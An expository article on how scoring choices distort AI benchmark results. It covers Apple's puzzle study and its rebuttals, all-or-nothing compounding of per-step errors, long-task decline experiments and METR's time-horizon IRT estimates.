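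Low effort could lower scores every autumn. Pupils may try less hard when the school year has just begun, and teachers who want to show a large gain by spring have little reason to push them. Kuhfeld, Soland and colleagues (2024), in *Testing an Explanation for Summer Learning Loss*, looked for signs of low effort in MAP data from about 2.7 million pupils around the summer of 2018. They checked how often pupils answered too fast to have read the question, how long the test took, the share of correct answers and the size of the standard error. These measures were much the same in spring and autumn. When the researchers removed pupils who showed signs of low effort, the estimated loss stayed between one and three points per month of summer.

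That makes careless guessing an unlikely explanation, but a pupil who reads each question without thinking very hard could pass all four checks. The share of right answers is especially uninformative because an adaptive test follows wrong answers with easier questions, so a pupil who makes little effort still gets about 50% right, but with a lower score.

None of these tests was designed to measure summer loss. Workman and colleagues note that a study with that purpose would use the same content in spring and autumn. Researchers could give each item to a random half of the pupils in spring and to the other half in autumn, so that no pupil saw the same question twice. Because the items would be the same, a lower success rate in autumn could not come from a harder form. It would mean that pupils had forgotten something or were trying less hard.

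## Apple's puzzle study: cut-off answers and impossible problems

Using larger versions of the same puzzle makes a test harder without changing its content. In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with reasoning models, language models that write out long working before they answer. They reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning. Critics replied the same month that some puzzles needed answers too long for the models to write, and that others had no solution. Both objections were right about the largest puzzles, but the collapse began at smaller sizes.

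### Four puzzles and a strict scorer

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may not sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

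The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers also tested Claude without the thinking mode and DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart that doesn't reason at length before answering. They collected 25 answers per puzzle and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A simulator checked each answer by carrying out its moves. An answer with any illegal move counted as wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest.

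On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. A score of zero on 25 answers is imprecise, because a model with a true success rate of 11% would still get all 25 wrong about one time in 20. The reasoning models wrote out longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, then shorter reasoning as accuracy approached zero, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini.

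Giving the models a recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the moves rather than finding the method. Shojaee and colleagues report the same result for Checker Jumping, but that algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs up from dead ends. The models still had to do the search, so that result is weaker evidence about their ability to follow steps.

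### Which Hanoi answers ran out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, attributed the Hanoi collapse to the token limit. Its listed first author is a language model, Claude Opus. In *On Illusion of Thinking*, the blogger msukhareva complained that people were sharing the reply as a complete refutation without checking it. A reader's comment there quotes Lawsen as saying that the reply was a joke, but its objections are still worth testing.

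The reply's first abstract stated that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" output limits at the reported failure points. This assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, so that the token count grows with the square of the number of moves. Lawsen's later version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) drops this assumption, and its abstract claims only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits. It also removes Claude as an author, because the preprint site's rules don't allow it to be one. The table compares the token estimates with and without the assumption, excluding any other text in the answer.

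| Disks | Moves | First version: list rewritten at every step | Later version: one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 81,000 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 325,000 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5.2 million | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 84 million | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 335 million | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 5.4 billion | 327,670 |

By the first formula, a model with 64,000 tokens could solve puzzles with at most six disks. The first version gave the limit as seven or eight because of an arithmetic error, which made the formula seem to match the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18% of its attempts, so it can't have been rewriting the list at every step.

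By the later formula, the token budget has room for the full list of moves for up to 12 disks. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven and eight disks, where the list takes up no more than 4% of the budget. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the limit at about 13 disks, but they wrongly describe this as the point where Apple's models failed. They add that the models' reasoning uses 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately complex puzzles. With that included, 12 disks would barely fit, but eight or ten would fit easily. In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

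The position of the first wrong move is better evidence than the token count, because a length limit can end a list of moves early but can't cause an illegal move in the middle of it. At eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and at ten disks around move 100 of 1,023.

These positions also allow a comparison between puzzle sizes. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the first 100 moves are the same for both. Yet the Apple researchers found that models sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If this were true on average, it would be good evidence of an excess decline, because the larger stack is the only difference. But the position of the first error also varies by chance, so finding this pattern sometimes doesn't show that it holds on average.

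*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which the puzzle always had ten disks and models had to give only the first c moves. The disks were labelled in random order to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a gradual build-up of small random errors. This suggests that the length of the move list is a major cause of the collapse, even when the answer is far below the token limit.

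### Models that stop early

In the later version of the reply, Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop. The evidence is an answer posted on Twitter, in which a model stopped listing Hanoi moves "to avoid making this too long". As msukhareva points out, this is a single example, and the person who posted it didn't expect it to explain the whole drop in performance.

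Early stopping would be consistent with the shorter reasoning on large puzzles, but it wouldn't explain illegal moves. The accuracy score can't show how often models stopped early, because a correct but unfinished list of moves and a list with an illegal move both score zero. If a model could finish the list when pressed, the zero would understate its ability.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reduced the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Neither a length limit nor a reluctance to write long lists explains this well. But one mistake still ended the whole attempt, so the scoring was as strict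 as before.

Splitting the task can also create new problems. When the researchers had two models take turns, performance got worse, and the pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials, the models made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the collapse happens because random word choice eventually introduces an error into a long list of moves. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next token. The Hanoi collapse came slightly earlier, at eight disks rather than nine. Random token choice was therefore probably not the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most likely token can be wrong too.

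### Puzzles with no solution

The objection to River Crossing is correct. A two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across the river and a three-seat boat at most five, while a boat with four or more seats can get any number across. Apple's researchers used a two-seat boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for all larger ones. Every puzzle with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero on them.

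Opus and Lawsen go further and claim that models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution. Showing this would take more evidence, because Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. To test whether a model can recognise an impossible puzzle, an evaluator has to include both solvable and unsolvable puzzles and check whether the model can tell which are which.

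Most models were already failing River Crossing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles did not cause the collapse. The first error came as early as move four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at three pairs even though it almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Apple's revised study leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs and still shows models failing from three pairs onward.

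Newer results suggest that this was a weakness of particular models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It easily solved the two-seat puzzles and reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes about 200 crossings. It did worst on five pairs with a three-seat boat.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these steps repeat until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the moves never break the safety rule. With a three-seat boat, at most five pairs can get across, and few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the item's difficulty, b.

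For this reason, Shojaee and colleagues were right not to fix the larger puzzles by adding a seat to the boat, which would have made them a different test. But the remaining curve covers only two to five pairs, and the boat's capacity changes between three and four. A change in score at that point could come from the different boat, just as it could come from the new test forms in the summer-learning studies.

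Blocks World has a milder problem because the prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, while the scorer accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score. Lawsen raises this point but doesn't estimate its effect. Repeating the test without the word "minimum" in the prompt would provide an estimate.

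### Writing a program instead of a list

Opus and Lawsen avoided the long list by asking several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" with under 5,000 tokens per answer, but give no accuracy figures and acknowledge that they ran too few trials for a firm result.

Even with more trials, this would test a different ability. To write the program, a model needs to know one rule: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top, using the same rule for each smaller stack. The program is about as long for 15 disks as for three, so there is little reason to expect scores on this test to fall as disks are added. To write the list, a model has to apply the rule hundreds of times without losing track of the pegs. A model may also have memorised the program, as msukhareva notes, because solutions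 are easy to find online.

The program test suggests that the models knew how to solve large Hanoi puzzles. Together with the finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help, this narrows the problem to execution. Whether careful execution counts as reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* criticizes the models harshly but notes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, which few would take as evidence that people can't reason.

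Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of tools on similar grounds, comparing it to a student using software in an exam on integration. Excluding tools is reasonable if the aim is to measure unaided execution, but someone deciding whether to use a model for real work will usually want to know what it can do with them.

When Khan and colleagues let o4-mini write and run Python code, it solved River Crossing with up to five pairs, and also with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. On the 20-pair puzzle, its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved the smaller puzzles with the same tool but gave an invalid answer for 20 pairs. The extra seat makes the 20-pair puzzle much easier than its size suggests, so the researchers overstate o4-mini's success when they describe it as far beyond the point of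 collapse in Apple's study.

### What newer models do

The 2025 scores are for the models of that time. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four. Across all nine, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. In River Crossing, these two kept succeeding at levels where the other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed.

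The Tower of Hanoi remained difficult. All six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed there despite having the best overall score. These results show that the point of failure moves as models change, but they don't show where it is today, because newer models have since replaced all six.

Utsho and colleagues' scoring was more informative than Apple's accuracy figure because it separated a "fail", where a complete answer broke a rule, from a "collapse", where the model gave no complete, readable answer. Collapses made up nearly half of outcomes for Kimi K2 Thinking but almost none for GPT-5 Pro. The collapse category still combines answers cut off by the token limit with answers in the wrong format. Because the researchers didn't raise the limit for harder puzzles, some collapses may be artefacts of it.

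### Scoring that separates the causes

A few changes to the scoring would have settled much of the argument over Apple's results. Before testing any model, an evaluator can run a search program on each River Crossing puzzle and remove the impossible ones, or use them as a separate test of whether models identify puzzles with no solution. This would have removed the zero scores on puzzles with six or more pairs, which were purely an artefact of including impossible puzzles.

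The scorer should also record how each answer ended: solved, illegal move, stopped by the model, cut off by the limit or unreadable. Leaving cut-off answers out of the average would create a new bias, because they are likely to be the longest. Rerunning them with a higher limit or reporting a range is better. If a model solves 5 of 25 puzzles, makes an illegal move in 12 and reaches the limit without an error in 8, its success rate without a limit would be between 20% and 52%.

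Finally, the scorer should record the first wrong move even in answers that were cut off. If move 50 is illegal and the answer hits the token limit at move 6,000, a higher limit would not have made the answer correct. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more detailed version in which the model writes down the new position after every move, so the scorer can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

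By these rules, a Hanoi score of zero with 13 or more disks and a 64,000-token limit does not measure ability, because even a correct list of moves would not have fitted. The early wrong moves with eight and ten disks, and in River Crossing with three pairs, were real failures for the models tested. The accuracy scores don't show how many other answers contained no mistakes but stopped early. Real failures also don't by themselves show an excess decline. An eight-disk solution has about twice as many moves as a seven-disk one, and so about twice as many chances to go wrong, so success should fall steeply even if the model's error rate per move stays the same.

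## Long chains of steps scored all or nothing

When one mistake spoils the whole answer, the expected fall in score depends on per-step accuracy, p, the chance of getting one step right given the steps before it. If p is constant, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. A model with 99% per-step accuracy completes 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

Taking the nth root of a model's score on n-step tasks gives its implied per-step accuracy. A model that completes 40% of 50-step tasks has an implied per-step accuracy of 98.2%, because 0.982 to the power of 50 is 0.40. In Apple's puzzle study, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, in 18% of its attempts. That implies 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it would solve nine disks 3% of the time and ten disks 0.1% of the time, so a drop to zero within two disks doesn't show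 that the model got worse at choosing moves.

Constant per-step accuracy is therefore the baseline for judging excess decline. Adding steps ordinarily lowers the score as pⁿ predicts, and the decline is excess only if p itself falls as the chain gets longer. The baseline alone can fall steeply. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that 99.9% accuracy per move gives only a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle right.

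### Where the baseline can go wrong

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* treats pⁿ as an upper bound, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. This doesn't follow under all-or-nothing scoring. The first mistake fails the task, so later mistakes cannot lower the score, which depends only on accuracy while the run is still perfect.

Averaging over unequal items has the opposite effect, making success on long chains higher than a single per-step accuracy would predict. Suppose a model has 99.9% per-step accuracy on half the items and 95% on the other half. It completes 79% of tasks at ten steps, which implies 97.7% accuracy per step and predicts 10% success at 100 steps. The actual success rate is 46%, because the model still completes most of the easier half. An evaluator who fits one per-step accuracy to the pooled scores could therefore miss an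 excess decline.

*CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how the running time of a chain of programs grows with its input, and its results show that the formula can be far off. Kimi-K3 got 63.8% right with one program and 38.8% with ten, whereas the formula predicts about 1% for ten (0.638 to the power of ten). Either its failures were concentrated in certain chains, or it often reached the right final answer despite a mistake along the way. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when the chain grew from one program to two, but nearly all its failures were timeouts, so its score is weak evidence of its accuracy per step.

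The formula also assumes that models don't recover from mistakes. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) supports this for arithmetic procedures, where accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. Giving credit when a model corrected a wrong first answer raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points. This measure would miss any mistakes that a model corrected before giving an answer.

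### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic was behind an earlier dispute about rising scores. Researchers had described some abilities as emergent because they seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing metrics create such jumps. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 60% to 90%, the chance of getting all five tokens of an answer right rises from 8% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2 to 0.5. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that softer metrics smooth some of the jumps, but others remain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice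 exam benchmark. Accuracy stayed at chance until the models' average error in predicting their training text fell below a threshold. The probability they gave to the right option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. Each answer is a single choice, so multiplying token accuracies can't explain that jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends partly on the task.

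For a fall in scores over longer tasks, the equivalent check is to score each step separately.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 100 sequences each, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

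All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. If its accuracy were constant, it would have to be below 95.5% per turn to fail that often. To test whether accuracy was constant, the researchers checked on every turn whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the turns went on.

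Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it could explain the fall in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which suggests that length contributes to the fall. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this second effect, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier ones are in the conversation history.

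Larger models performed better over many turns. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to give correct answers rather than continue the pattern in the text. The set-up also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Models without thinking improved when the researchers removed older turns from the conversation.

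Only the length effect can make an all-or-nothing score fall faster than pⁿ, since self-conditioning begins after the first mistake, when the chain has already failed. Self-conditioning matters when a test gives partial credit or when a model can go back and fix its work.

Badly formatted answers also counted as errors. Sinha and colleagues describe the rate as low, at around 10% for most models, but all-or-nothing scoring magnifies its effect. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being badly formatted, only 21% of 15-turn sequences would be free of formatting errors. The errors probably cluster in the same sequences, so fewer sequences would be affected than this estimate implies. Reporting scores with and without the badly formatted answers would show how much of the fall they cause.

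A longer conversation also doesn't damage every kind of step equally. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, even over many turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up with the same Qwen3 models, found that a written counter, which needed only +1 at each step, stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

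Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, these results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points allowed GPT-5 to handle a list five times as long.

### Predicting long tasks from short ones

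Real work seldom divides into identical steps. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the baseline for coding agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They distinguish three sources of decline and suggest a control for each.

| Source of decline | What changes in longer tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Error compounding | More stages have to succeed, but none is harder | Measure each stage separately and multiply the success rates |
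| Harder local work | The individual stages are more difficult | Match the difficulty of the stages in short and long tasks |
| History dependence | Earlier text, errors or changes make later stages harder | Compare the full history with one that the tester has reset, shortened or repaired |

Suppose an agent has to make four repairs to a program. The tester first runs the agent on each repair separately, starting from code in which the earlier repairs are already correct. If it succeeds 80% of the time on each, the predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The tester then has the same agent attempt the whole task. Failures on individual repairs would be enough to explain a success rate near 41%, but not one of 10%.

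Peng and colleagues summarise the shortfall as the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success, which they call the horizon residual. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, so the predicted success rate was about four times the actual rate. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, their error formula gives a 95% interval for that ratio of about 1.7 to 10. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the whole task, where the agent succeeded only five times, so extra testing should go there.

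A positive residual is evidence of an excess decline only if the short and long tests are otherwise alike. Starting an agent at the third repair may reveal where the bug is, which makes the short test easier and the prediction too high. Separate tests may also give the agent more time or tokens in total. Peng and colleagues recommend matching total time and tokens, and repeating the calculation with other reasonable ways of dividing the task, because how the task is divided could change the sign of the residual.

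They propose the method without testing it, and they found no earlier study that carried out all of it. The closest existing evidence on history dependence comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier fixes were correct and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Of 663 later failures in one setting, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had solved from correct code. This count is weaker evidence than the fall in average accuracy, because an agent may fail on a second attempt at a bug it solved once, whatever code it starts from.

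Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, reports scores of roughly 80% or more on separate stages but at best 38% when an agent works through them continuously. Nobody has yet used the separate scores to predict the continuous one. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, compounding alone would lower the success rate of a stage that depended on three earlier ones to 41%.

### Varying the number of steps

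*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of steps from 5 to 50 while keeping the kind of task the same. In the grid task, models rotate and shift the contents of a 3×3 grid. In the pointer task, they update seven variables that must always hold different digits. In a third task, they answer questions about alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others.

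The researchers fitted pⁿ to each model's scores on each task and concluded that accuracy per step was roughly constant. The table compares their fit with the actual scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Steps | Pointers: actual | Pointers: predicted (p = 0.987) | Grid: actual | Grid: predicted (p = 0.929) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 8% | 23% |
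| 30 | 58% | 68% | 10% | 11% |
| 40 | 58% | 59% | 8% | 5% |
| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 3% |

Each score comes from 40 trials, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, and chance alone can separate two scores near 50% by 20 points. At this precision, the pointer scores are consistent with constant accuracy, but they don't quite rule out a modest excess decline, because a true rate of 40% at 50 steps would be about 1.9 standard errors below the observed 55%.

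Claude's grid scores do not fit the formula. They were much lower than predicted at 10 and 20 steps, then levelled off at around 10% where the formula predicts scores near zero. A mixture of easy and hard grids would produce this pattern. So would lucky answers, since 21% of Claude's correct grid answers followed incorrect working, compared with 14.5% across the whole benchmark.

On the alliance task, Claude scored 35% at five steps and 5% at ten, and no other model solved any ten-step problem. Chapra and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture is responsible, but a simpler reading is that each step is hard. A score of 35% at five steps implies 81% accuracy per step, which predicts 12% at ten steps, or about five correct answers in 40. Claude got two, a difference that chance could explain. A prompt that labelled each agent's position also raised Claude's score at 15 steps from 0%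 to 20%, so the limit isn't completely fixed.

The benchmark's five models are old, and none are reasoning models. Much newer models also score lower on longer tasks. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that simulates 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks fell to roughly a fifth of its short-task score when tasks reached 13 steps. Without a matched baseline, that drop could be due entirely to errors compounding across steps in the ordinary way.

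### The same steps inside a longer task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares identical steps, so it doesn't need a pⁿ baseline. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, and Zhao scores the first 24 steps in both.

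In the first of four preregistered experiments, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with reasoning on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one. By the formula, the error rate per step rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The fall in accuracy recurred in two further experiments with new problems, by 13 to 14 points in one and 9.5 in the other. In the fourth, gpt-oss-20b scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

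Zhao then looked for the cause. A longer task needs both longer lists in the prompt and more steps in the answer. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the model long lists but added an instruction to output only the first half of the values. Another version used the same instruction with short lists. The table breaks down the fall in accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
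|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More steps requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists account for about half of the fall on gpt-oss-20b and for all of it on Qwen3-8B, where the effect of requesting more steps was too small to distinguish from zero. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt but led the model to write about 40% more, so the cause could be harder lookups or longer reasoning.

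This is strong evidence of excess decline because the comparison holds the content of the steps constant. Each problem serves as its own control, so a different mix of easy and hard problems can't produce the fall. The extra steps don't count towards the score, which rules out ordinary compounding. The result also doesn't depend on an estimate of difficulty or on the assumption that errors are independent from step to step. If length made no difference, scores would be as likely to be higher on the long version of a problem as on the short one. In the first experiment, scores were higher on the short version for 65 problems, higher on the long version for 17 and equal for 18.

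Cut-off answers can't explain the result either. Qwen3-8B reached its token limit in at most two of 800 runs in any condition. With gpt-oss-20b, 69 of the 800 long runs gave no readable answer, but counting them all as correct on the shared steps still leaves a fall of at least 22.8 points.

Accuracy also fell within the long runs. If the last 24 steps were as easy as the first 24, the chance of completing all 48 would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the actual completion rate was 49.5 percentage points lower. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rates returned to about those of a short task. So the steps themselves were no harder, although the restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning.

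Zhao did not register the plans externally, so the only evidence of when they were written is Zhao's own records. The experiments cover two fairly small models and one artificial task, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. They were designed to test an assumption behind time-horizon curves, that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The curves cannot be used to check this because they compare different tasks of different lengths.

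## METR's time horizon and the shortage of long tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, orders its tasks by how long they take people rather than by how many steps they have. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the human working time of tasks on which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much faster.

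Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. For one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Where there are no usable times, METR substitutes an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

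P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT model, with ln h as the ability θ, ln t as the difficulty b and β as the discrimination a. The common practice is to give each task its own discrimination, but METR gives each language model its own instead.

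A bigger difference from ordinary item response theory (IRT) is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take to complete a task, not on the answers of the models under test. If every language model did badly on long tasks, an ordinary IRT fit would treat that weakness as task difficulty, but METR's method would still show it as low success. This advantage depends on human time being a good measure of how hard a task is for a language model.

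The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted 50% horizon was 12 hours and the fitted 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that β, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third.

### Precision at one level of ability

The conditional standard error shows how precisely a set of tasks measures a particular model. It is calculated by comparing how well different values of θ explain the results.

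Let x be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results if the ability were θ:

L(θ) = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

The estimate of ability is the value of θ where L is highest. Because P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P), the slope of L works out as Σ a(x − P). The slope is zero at the peak, where the expected successes match the actual ones, weighted by discrimination. If L falls away sharply on both sides, the results rule out most other abilities. If the peak is nearly flat, many abilities explain them almost equally well. The sharpness is the rate at which the slope falls as θ rises, and it is called the test information:

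I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

The standard error is approximately 1/√I(θ). An item contributes the most information when P is 50%, because P(1 − P) then peaks at 0.25. For 25 items with a = 1 whose difficulty equals the model's ability, the information is 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, and the standard error is 1/√6.25, or 0.40 logits. If the items are three logits easier, the model solves 95% of them, the information drops to 1.13 and the standard error rises to 0.94.

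| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of success | Standard error with 25 items | Approximate number of items needed for 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.45 | 32 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.62 | 60 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.94 | 138 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.50 | 354 |

Scores on the easy items vary less from one trial to the next. On the matched items, the model gets 12.5 right on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, while on the easy ones it gets 23.8 with a standard deviation of 1.1. But one extra logit of ability adds about six correct answers on the matched items and only about one on the easy ones, so the easy items measure ability less precisely even though their scores are less noisy. Guessing would reduce the information further.

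A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty of most of the tasks is in this position. It has a 30% chance of getting all 25 easy items right. If it does, the best-fitting ability estimate is infinite, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score better. Such results set a lower limit on the model's ability but hardly any upper limit.

### Thirty-one long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. The other 26 have estimated times. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

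For a model like Claude Opus 4.6, the shallow slope makes the horizon estimate even less precise, because information depends on the square of a. With a = 0.6, 25 tasks exactly at the model's horizon give an information of 2.25 and a standard error of 0.67 on the scale of ln h. A 95% interval would then extend by a factor of 3.7 in each direction, so an estimate of 12 hours would have an interval from about 3 to 44 hours.

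The published interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is about as wide (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. The match with the formula is only rough, because METR gets its intervals by repeatedly resampling the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts. The interval's upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while its lower end is less than half of it. This lopsidedness is expected when few tasks are hard enough to set an upper limit.

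Adding long tasks makes time horizon estimates more precise. When the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, the interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

The new tasks also changed the estimates. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Some of the change was random, and most of the new estimates stayed inside the old intervals, but METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. If human time measured difficulty perfectly, changing the tasks would affect only the precision of the estimates. The summer-learning studies had a similar problem with new test forms, although METR kept 155 tasks, some of them revised.

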